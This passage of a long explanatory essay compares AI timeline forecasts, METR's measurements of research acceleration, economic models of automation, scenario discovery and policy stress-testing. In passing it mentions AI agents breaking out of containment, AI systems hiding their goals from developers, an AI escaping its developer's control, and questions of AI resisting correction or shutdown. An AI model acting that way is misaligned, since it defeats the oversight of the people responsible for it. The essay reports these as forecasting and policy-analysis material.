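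In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own survey of AI use, published the same month, distinguished speed from value (METR, 2026). For example, a programmer who uses AI to build ten minor tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build has done a lot of work quickly, but the company may have gained little.

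Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If coding is half the work and people still have to do the rest, even instant coding only doubles the pace. Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasons from this limit that if a company's output of code rises by more than the limit allows, AI is probably helping with the other work too. One reader replied that developers may just be testing more ideas because code is easier to produce, and finding good ones about as often as before.

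Revenue has the advantage of not depending on people's opinions of their own productivity. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold each year, and that its coding tool, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of release. But revenue also reflects prices, competition and marketing, and forecasters still have to guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

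All three approaches gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their agreement is weaker support than agreement between three separate models would be, because the same forecasters chose the inputs and the approaches differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs.

### METR's task lengths of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is slightly shorter than the four months Kokotajlo assumed in April and clearly shorter than Lifland's 4.5 months. They also reported that publicly available models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

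A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a one-year horizon in the autumn of 2028. That date is for a 50 percent success rate. Kokotajlo requires a one-year horizon at 80 percent, which would take longer to reach unless growth accelerates.

Individual measurements are also very uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. A trend through many models is less uncertain than any one measurement, but only if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

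METR also tested judgement, which matters for the research taste in the AI Futures Model. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results. A company could therefore automate its coding on schedule but wait much longer for AI that chooses good experiments.

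OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Taken at face value, this implies a 50 percent horizon of less than four hours, far below METR's 27 hours. The agents were also much better at some types of work than others, succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

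Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart and *AI 2027* greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening. Naam is right that they overstate what AI can do, but OpenAI's figures are less clear about how fast it is improving. In March, agents succeeded at 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they succeeded at 35 percent of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

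Naam's comparison uses an 80 percent success rate, at which the horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. Both results could be true if agents are taking on longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This would matter for the automated coder, because Kokotajlo's requirement is also 80 percent success.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second METR report that month, measured the feedback loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. The report concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

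The main evidence of acceleration was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

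Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not have been surprised if the true value were near 1.3 or 3.

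Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for research automation by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

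Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, a much larger figure than the doubling in the pace of progress. Under the research equation, both could be true if the exponent on labour is low. If 12 times the labour makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the exponent is about 0.21, since 12^0.21 is about 1.7. An exponent that low would mean that chips or duplicated effort severely limit research. Exaggerated self-reports would explain the difference just as well.

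### The forecasts after METR's report

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, reaching that pace five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 percent chance of at least that much acceleration by November.

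The forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, all came to think that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
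| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

These dates are less independent than they look, because several methods use Anthropic's own data and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasters. The last method also discards most of the original forecast. If fewer than 4 percent of the runs reach 1.7, the method keeps only those, and they tend to have the strongest feedback. If METR's estimate is too high, the method selects the wrong runs. When the forecasters also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

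Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because of the urgency, and that their modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their research was going.

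Applying the formula for coding speed-up to the overall pace of progress shows how sensitive the forecast is to METR's number. An excess that rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November doubled every 3.3 months, and at that rate progress would be five times as fast as normal by July 2027. Suppose instead that Anthropic's true pace in November was 1.3 times the old rate, the lower figure that would not have surprised METR, and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the excess. The excess due to AI would then be 0.24, and if the May figure was right, progress would not reach the five-fold pace until 2034. A lower figure for May would make that date earlier again, so forecasters would learn more from measuring the same company again in the same way than from another method of extrapolating from the first measurement.

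## What formal models add to stories and what they leave out

METR's measurement of Anthropic moved several forecasts by a year or more because the forecasters had formulas to put the new number into. Someone writing a story in which research speeds up in 2028 can change that date too, but has no rule for how far one measurement should move it.

Formal models improve on stories in four main ways. Modellers have to state the assumptions behind a result, and their quantities have to fit together. They can also use the same equations to produce many futures instead of one, and change the inputs one at a time to find out which matter most. The models' omissions are mostly politics, trust and events that nobody thought to include. Economic models of AI show these strengths and omissions clearly because they deal with questions that story writers often settle in a sentence, such as whether people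 will still earn a living.

### Stating what the answer depends on

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all human work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises over time. The economy needs some of each task, so a surplus of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

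With the values the two economists chose for their simulations, output is:

*Y* = *A* ÷ (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*)

Here Φ (phi) is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers), *L* is the amount of labour and *A* is productivity. The formula holds as long as labour is scarce, meaning that *K*/*L* is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Below that ratio, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do. Output is then *A* × (*K* + *L*), and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

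The table applies these formulas with Korinek and Suh's values of *A* = 0.5 and *L* = 1. The first row is their starting point.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 4.56 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 5.10 | 0.50 |

If machines learn to do 80 percent of tasks and the amount of capital stays the same, output rises by nearly a third but wages fall by more than half. Doubling the capital more than reverses the fall in wages, because people are again scarce in the remaining fifth of the work. Once machines can do everything, more capital still raises output but no longer raises wages. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulated four versions of it.

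| Scenario | Pace of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep up |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output eventually grows by 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
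| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20-year and 5-year dates come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. They are inputs to the model, so it provides no evidence about when AGI will arrive. The model does show how wages depend on the pace of automation, which isn't obvious. If the share of human-only tasks shrinks by 5 percent a year, wages grow by 10 percent a year in the long run. If it shrinks by 15 percent a year, wages grow by only 6 percent, and above 18 percent they collapse. Two people who disagree about whether automation is good for workers may therefore disagree only about its speed. Korinek's plain-language summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), concludes from the differences between the scenarios that economic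 policy must be able to adapt.

Stating the assumptions also lets critics see what is missing. The basic model has no land or minerals, whose supply people can't increase. When Korinek and Suh added such a resource and gave it a tenth of all income, even the business-as-usual scenario ended badly for workers. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarce. The optimistic result had depended on being able to accumulate capital without limit.

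### Making the quantities fit together

A story can describe enormous data centres, rapid research and general prosperity in the same year without explaining how the world pays for them all, but a model of the whole economy has to fund them from one budget. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) has such a budget and repeats the following cycle.

1. The world divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into better hardware and software.
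2. Spending on chips, multiplied by the efficiency of hardware and software, gives the effective compute available. As in the models of AI research, each improvement in efficiency can take more work than the last.
3. Developers use some of the compute for training, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Using more compute to run a model can partly make up for a smaller training run. In Epoch AI's example, running a system with 100 times as much compute is worth a training run ten times as large.
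4. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", who produce output together with people and capital.

In the model, an imaginary planner makes all the choices to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The main result is that growth accelerates well before AI can do every task. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, which they call explosive, requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

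A rough calculation shows why 30 percent could be enough. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for 30 percent of tasks and the people who did them move to the other 70 percent. With GATE's default setting for how strongly tasks bottleneck one another, the economy's total labour input rises about 2.5-fold under the standard formula. Spread over five years, that is 20 percent a year. If the displaced people don't find other work, the increase is only 1.7-fold, or about 12 percent a year. Output would grow more slowly than this until there was enough capital for all the new labour to use, but AI would be taking over further tasks in the meantime.

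This accounting keeps GATE's quantities consistent with one another, but it can't correct a bad premise. Epoch AI assumed that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation, and that AI without a body can replace people even in physical work. A builder or a nurse might reasonably reject the result because of these assumptions.

### Ranges, and which inputs matter

Anyone can change GATE's inputs on a website and compare the results. Epoch AI found growth of about 6 to 60 percent a year while automation was under way, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. This range is more informative than one story about a boom because it shows how widely outcomes can vary under the model's assumptions. However, it doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Every run also uses the same equations, so if they omit something important, the true growth rate could fall outside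 the range.

Potlogea and Ho also used the model to test which objections affect its results. They added three obstacles: AI companies that capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

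In GATE, investors' doubts about AI reduced investment much more than limits on how much of its value companies could capture. The model's planner initially spent 24 percent of world output on AI. Letting companies capture less of the value barely changed that share, but adding investors who thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks cut it to about 15 percent. An economist with time to study only one of these obstacles should therefore study what investors expect.

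Korinek and Suh's formula for the growth rate after full automation is simple enough that one can rank its inputs by hand. The rate equals (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) ÷ *η*, where *ρ* (rho) is the household's impatience, *δ* (delta) is the rate at which capital wears out and *η* (eta) is the household's dislike of uneven consumption. Their values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2, or 18 percent.

| Change to one input | Growth after full automation |
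|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| *η* from 2 to 3 | 12% |
| *A* from 0.5 to 0.4 | 13% |
| *ρ* from 0.04 to 0.02 | 19% |
| *δ* from 0.10 to 0.08 | 19% |

The formula leaves out how much tasks hold one another back. Economists in this field argue about that more than almost anything else. It strongly affects wages before full automation, but in this model it has no effect on growth afterwards. The ranking depends on how much each input changes, so someone still has to judge which changes are realistic.

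### When a precise result is wrong

GATE also shows how a model can produce precise figures that its makers don't believe. Its default settings imply growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a description of how the main forces interact, not as exact predictions.

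Potlogea and Ho nevertheless take the $25 trillion as some evidence that the world is investing too little. They reason that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would justify a huge investment. They also admit that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. GATE can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it leaves out the competing companies, interest rates and share prices that an economist would examine to find out whether investors were making a mistake.

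They also acknowledge that when early results looked too extreme, they considered which obstacles might "tame" them, then worried that adding enough obstacles would force the model to produce whatever answer seemed sensible. Partly for this reason, they left the obstacles out of the default version. Adding them would have been much like a novelist softening an implausible chapter, but readers are less likely to suspect that kind of adjustment in an equation.

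GATE's critics disagree about the direction of its errors. Some say it neglects robots, the slow spread of new technology and the market power of AI companies. Others say it underestimates AI, because it leaves out progress in other technologies and doesn't allow software to improve very rapidly without growth in the rest of the economy. Criticism from both sides is a weak reason to take the results seriously, although Potlogea and Ho treat it as one, because errors in opposite directions need not be the same size. Their more modest conclusion is better supported. They argue that a fairly standard economic model produces large accelerations in growth under many settings, so economists who are nearly certain that none will happen should be able to name the setting they reject.

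### Adding numbers to a finished story

The simplest way to combine stories and formal models is to write the story first and then choose numbers that fit it. The Centre for Future Generations did this for its five scenarios, using two measures.

One was the size of the largest training run each year. The Centre started from an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and gave each scenario an annual growth factor and a slowdown factor for limits on power, chips and data. A lower slowdown factor means growth fades faster.

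| Scenario | Initial growth per year | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5× | 0.7 |
| Big AI | 3× | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | 3.25× | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | 3.25× | 0.875 |
| Take-off | 3.5× | 0.9 |

Small differences in the annual growth factor compound. Even without any slowdown, five years at a factor of 2.5 multiplies the size of a training run by 98, and five years at 3.5 multiplies it by 525.

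The second measure was the score on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from METR. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution. The best model of 2024 scored 0.75. The score rises by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the Centre's slower scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones. The Centre expected scores to level off before about 1.7.

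These numbers come from the stories, so they can't be evidence for the stories. The Take-off scenario has the highest growth factor because the Centre had already decided it was the fastest. The Centre calls the benchmark figures demonstrative and says that comparisons between scenarios are more useful than any single value.

Numbers of this kind can still expose tension within a story. The plot of Plateau depends on one company's gamble on an enormous training run in 2027, but the slowdown factor makes the largest run grow by a smaller multiple that year than in either of the two years before. The Centre's list of events that push computing power above or below its trend doesn't include this run. The run could still be enormous in absolute terms, so this may only be a matter of wording. Either way, a writer who noticed the tension would have to explain why a modest step up in size was such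 a gamble, or make the step bigger.

### Letting stories and models correct each other

Climate researchers have gone further with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how the world could develop up to 2100. The pathways describe a turn towards sustainability, a continuation of past trends, rivalry between regions, growing inequality, and rapid growth based on fossil fuels. Researchers first wrote a short narrative for each pathway and a table of what it implied for factors such as education, trade and technology. Demographers and economists then turned these into projections of population, urbanisation and income. Finally, six teams used the projections in their own models of energy, land use and emissions.

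The narratives determined inputs that the energy models couldn't have supplied. For example, regional rivalry has a large population in 2100 because, in that story, poor countries invest little in education and birth rates stay high. The models then showed that some narratives didn't fit some climate outcomes. Riahi and colleagues reported in 2017 that none of the teams could find a way to meet a target roughly equivalent to 2°C of warming in the world of regional rivalry. Only the fossil-fuelled pathway produced emissions high enough to match the most extreme climate scenario then in use. Anyone writing a scenario in which a divided world meets the 2°C target now has to explain what those models missed.

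Running several models on one story also separates uncertainty about the story from uncertainty about the models. If six models give different emissions for the same pathway, the difference comes from how they represent the world. However, average income keeps rising in all five pathways, so planners can't use them to see what would happen to the climate if the world economy shrank for decades.

*Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) points to climate assessments as an example of combining qualitative scenarios with quantitative models. Work on transformative AI has both but has barely combined them. The British government's scenarios score AI on five-point scales, GATE's inputs include the cost of expanding chip production, and the AI Futures Model needs a figure for research taste. Running a British scenario through the other two would therefore mean inventing most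 of the inputs. An easy first step would be a shared table assigning each well-known story a growth rate for computing power, a pace of automation and a level of investment. Different teams could then check whether their models give different results for the same scenario.

Such comparisons would also help bring scrutiny of influential AI models closer to the level in climate research, as Sarma and colleagues want. They want outsiders to challenge the central assumptions, test how sensitive the results are and compare predictions with events.

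### Scenario discovery

Analysts at RAND developed a method called "scenario discovery", in which they run a model thousands of times and use the results to decide which stories are worth writing. The usual order is to write the stories first and then model them. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes the aim of scenario discovery as finding the plausible conditions under which a policy leads to unacceptable results.

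The analyst starts with a policy, a model and a definition of failure. A computer runs the model with many combinations of inputs and marks each run as a success or a failure. An algorithm, usually the patient rule induction method (PRIM), then searches for a simple description of the failures.

1. Start with a "box" that contains all the runs.
2. For each input, work out what would happen if the box lost a thin slice of runs, such as the 5 percent with the lowest or highest values.
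3. Make the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box is small.
5. Look back at the whole series of boxes and choose one.

The method is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time, so an early mistake has a limited effect. TMIP-EMAT's *PRIM*, a guide to software for transport planners, recommends hundreds or thousands of runs but sets no minimum.

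In the toy model of automated research, for example, if AI does a fifth of the research at the start, it does all of it after 0.32/*k* years, where *k* is the speed parameter. Suppose a government is preparing a law to license automated AI research, and the policy fails if AI is doing all the research before the law takes effect. The value of *k* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, and the law could take from one to five years. The number of inspectors is also unknown. If the analyst spreads 10,000 runs evenly across these ranges, the policy fails in about 3,940 of them.

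Removing the 500 runs with the quickest legislation removes no failures, so the proportion of failures rises from 39 to 41 percent. Removing the 500 runs with the lowest *k* does the same. The number of inspectors doesn't affect which comes first, so cutting by it doesn't raise the proportion, and the analyst leaves it out of the description. After many more cuts, the analyst might consider the following boxes, with their boundaries rounded.

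| Box | Runs | Failures | Runs in the box that fail | Share of all failures in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10,000 | 3,940 | 39% | 100% |
| *k* above 0.08 and a law that takes over 3 years | 3,500 | 3,200 | 91% | 81% |
| *k* above 0.10 and a law that takes over 3 years | 2,500 | 2,480 | 99% | 63% |

Analysts call the fourth column density and the last one coverage. A smaller box usually has higher density but lower coverage, so the analyst has to choose between them. The middle box seems best here because it captures four fifths of the failures in a description short enough to remember: research speeds up fairly quickly, and the law takes more than three years. In most of the failures it misses, the law arrives sooner but research moves even faster. The analyst could search for a second box to describe those.

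The box then needs a story, because officials will want to know why a law might take more than three years, and the model includes only the delay, not its causes. A writer can supply a cause, such as a lost election, a lawsuit or a dispute over which companies the law covers. Unlike most scenario writers, this writer already knows that the future being described matters to the policy.

The 39 percent in the example depends on the ranges the analyst chose and on spreading the runs evenly across them, so it isn't the probability of failure. Scenario discovery also works less well when inputs interact in complicated ways, because a straight-sided box may not fit the region of failure. Slow models are also an obstacle, though researchers have reduced the number of runs needed by 75 percent on average by training a fast statistical model to imitate the slow one.

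California's water planners have used scenarios found in this way to compare strategies for supplying cities and farms in the Central Valley. For transformative AI, the idea is still mainly a proposal. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests building a free model that generates tens of thousands of futures, varying factors such as how China might blockade or invade Taiwan and what happens to Taiwan's chip factories. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. Someone may have, perhaps at RAND, whose centre for planning under deep uncertainty has published conference proceedings on AI (RAND, 2025).

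The proposal also warns that if several think tanks test their plans on versions of the same model, they could all be unprepared for whatever the model leaves out. Groups that plan separately make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones.

GATE is fast enough to run thousands of times, and its users can already simulate limits on the size of training runs or taxes on hardware. But it doesn't calculate wages, so an analyst couldn't use a collapse in pay as a criterion for failure. Korinek and Suh's model does, and using it to find which combinations of automation speed, savings and scarce resources make a policy fail workers would be a manageable first project.

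### Mapping an argument

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns questions that have no natural unit of measurement, such as whether a trained system could develop goals its developers didn't intend. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to give such questions a formal structure. Its 2022 report, by Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, presents a large diagram in which each box is a hypothesis and each arrow shows that one hypothesis affects another. The diagram starts with general beliefs about intelligence, continues through routes to advanced AI and the speed of takeoff, and ends with ways people might lose control. It also includes the effects of safety research.

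Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can use the map to find the box where they disagree with someone who is worried. A story would show only one route through the map. The project also made an early software version that could accept probabilities. A comment on the post *Rebooting AI Governance* quotes the project's longer-term plan to calculate the chance of transformative AI by a given date, of a particular catastrophe, or of a proposed safety approach working.

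Estimating the probabilities is much harder than drawing the arrows. If a hypothesis depends on five others, each of which is either true or false, someone has to estimate its probability in 2⁵ = 32 different situations. Few experts have 32 separate opinions on whether, say, an AI system would resist correction. Modellers can use a simpler rule to fill in the numbers, but then the results depend heavily on that rule. The map is therefore more convincing as a guide to where people disagree than as a way of calculating risk.

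### Detail makes a story vivid and less likely

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the story is unlikely even though each step is likely given the ones before it. At 95 percent per step, the chance is still only about 60 percent.

Readers tend to find a story more probable when it has more detail, but adding detail can't make it more probable. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a series of experiments on this effect. In the best known, they described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent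 chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

Another of their experiments is closer to scenario planning. In 1982, they asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14 percent. The other group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break an average of 0.47 percent, so expertise evidently didn't protect the forecasters from the error.

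The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The mention of Poland may have made a far-fetched sequence seem likely, or it may have reminded people of a real danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. The best defence of detailed scenarios is that they reveal routes to an outcome that a bare question doesn't bring to mind. A reader can keep that benefit by raising the estimate for the general outcome, such as a company losing control of its AI, while giving the particular story a much lower one.

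Asking for counts instead of percentages also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent gave the second group a higher figure than the first. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did so. Writers of AI scenarios could likewise ask readers to imagine 100 futures and say in how many a given event happens.

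Models also contain long chains of assumptions, which are harder for readers to count in a set of equations than the steps in a story. GATE's growth figures depend on the assumptions that compute is the main driver of AI, that every task can be automated and that investment is well coordinated. If each of these independently has an 80 percent chance of being close enough to the truth, all three hold only about half the time. The choice of inputs adds further uncertainty.

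### Politics, trust and surprise

In GATE, one planner makes every investment decision for the benefit of everyone, so the model has no companies that rush to beat a rival or hide what their systems can do. The planner also stops training AI once the AI can do every human task, because the equations give no value to abilities beyond those of people. A real company with competitors would presumably keep training more capable systems.

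Korinek and Suh's basic model has one typical household, which owns all the capital and does all the work. When its wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50, it becomes richer, because its income from capital rises by more than its wage falls. In a real country, the people who lose wages and the people who own data centres are mostly different people. The same figures are therefore consistent with a boom or a disaster, depending on who owns the capital and whether governments tax it. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment largely concerns what happens to elections and public services after wages fall like this.

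Formal models can include some of society's choices about automation. Korinek and Suh added "nostalgic jobs" to one version of their model. These are jobs, such as those of judges and priests, that society keeps for people even though machines could do them. With enough of them, wages continue to grow after full automation becomes possible. Korinek and Suh also calculated that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing share of output. A government can learn from these results what it could gain from such a policy, but not how it would keep a coalition together while neighbouring countries automated their courts and grew faster.

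Trust is harder to model, because it can change with a single event, such as the invention of a lie detector in one of the AI Futures Project's games. A modeller could represent trust as a number between 0 and 1, but would have to think of the lie detector in advance to know that the number might jump.

Townend and colleagues say that formal methods often fail to anticipate events such as financial crashes, pandemics and the rise of social media. Writers, too, can only include surprises that occur to them, but adding one takes them much less work. An author can insert a leak, a coup or a change of heart in a paragraph and follow its effects for a few pages, whereas a modeller has to define a new variable, find data for it and connect it to the rest of the model.

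## Testing policies against scenarios

Officials can ask whether a proposed policy would still work in each scenario, which planners call stress-testing. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also hold a costly measure in reserve until a trigger point, an observable event that they agree in advance will put it into effect.

### One law in five futures

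Suppose the British government is considering a law that would make AI developers report serious incidents within three days. These might include an AI system escaping its developer's control or helping criminals shut down a hospital. LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory reporting after AI agents had broken out of containment, because it thought companies' voluntary reports were insufficient. It also called for powers to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use AI internally.

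The Government Office for Science advises policy teams to ask what each of its five 2026 scenarios would mean for their area. The answers below are the author's illustration, not an official assessment.

| Scenario | How the reporting law performs | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Works, but most incidents are minor, such as agents deleting documents, and reports could swamp the regulator | A higher threshold for reporting |
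| Open Frontier | Largely fails, because developers can't see what people do with models they have downloaded, and many of those developers are Chinese | Duties on the firms that run the models |
| Augmented Growth | Works well, because allies share safety standards and can pool their reports, though some may hide incidents | Powers to investigate |
| Transformation Economy | Works, but does nothing about the main harm, which is unemployment | A separate policy on jobs |
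| Take-Off | Comes too late, because AI systems hide their goals and developers don't know there is anything to report | Inspectors inside the companies, and an emergency plan |

Powers to investigate would also help in Open Frontier and Take-Off, so the department has good reason to include them in the first draft. It could delay the duties on firms that run open-weight models until a trigger point, such as those models coming within six months of the best closed ones. The law's failure in Take-Off isn't a reason to drop it, since it does little harm there and some good elsewhere. But officials who relied on it alone would be unprepared for the most dangerous of the five futures. Analysts with a fast model could use scenario discovery to look for such failures across thousands of futures.

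The scenarios leave out new British policy so that departments can run tests like this one. If Open Frontier already included a British incident-reporting law, officials couldn't tell how much damage the law had prevented. However, Augmented Growth does include some new British policy, because in it the European Union agrees on safety standards with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries that includes Britain. A department that wanted to test a plan for such standards would first have to remove them from the scenario.

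Backcasting is more useful when nobody has drafted a policy yet. Suppose that by January 2030 the government wants to have inspectors who can investigate any serious incident within a day. If they need a year's training, the law has to be in force and the inspectors hired by January 2029. If Parliament takes 18 months to pass the law, ministers have to introduce it by July 2027 and start drafting now. In the Take-Off scenario, leading AI systems outperform experts at almost every mental task from 2029, so the inspectors would still be in training when the government first needed them.

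### Writing the story in which a policy succeeds

Stress-testing checks how one policy would fare in several futures written by someone else. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that people who recommend a policy write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and look for where the story stops being plausible. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any government or company has an obvious reason to act differently.

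Proposals to retrain workers rely on the fact that earlier technologies created new jobs. Someone writing a scenario around such a proposal has to name the jobs that displaced office workers move into, and then explain why AI doesn't soon do those too. Someone who wants the United States to beat China to AGI has to say what the United States does with its lead. It could sabotage China's AI projects, sell China access or simply enjoy a year of rapid growth, and these choices lead to very different worlds.

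The project's main worked example tests liability laws, which make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, against a decision in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has to decide whether to shut down Agent-4, which has made the company's research 50 times as fast, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A liability law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it has little effect on this decision, because a company that loses control of a superintelligence won't be around to pay damages.

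A supporter of liability could reply that the story is implausible, or that the law was only meant to solve part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. It suggests that supporters then write a story in which the law does matter and consider how far it departs from their main expectations. A story set in Slow Burn would depart very little, because criminals hijack AI agents, courts still work, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to secure its products. The liability example therefore shows that such a law can't stop a race to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that legislators should reject it.

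The test can also improve a plan. In its next scenario, the project's writers wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before AI could do all coding, but they realised that neither country could check whether the other had complied, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. Although they were writing the story forwards, they in effect used backcasting when they went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology. The change also altered what they thought governments should do now.

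One reader objected that real leaders don't reliably follow their incentives, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan can rely on a leader behaving irrationally if its author explains why that is likely. This is fair, but it makes the test depend heavily on the author's judgement. Authors also choose the events in their stories, so they can rescue a weak policy with a convenient event. The project therefore treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement.

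### How *AI 2040: Plan A* would work

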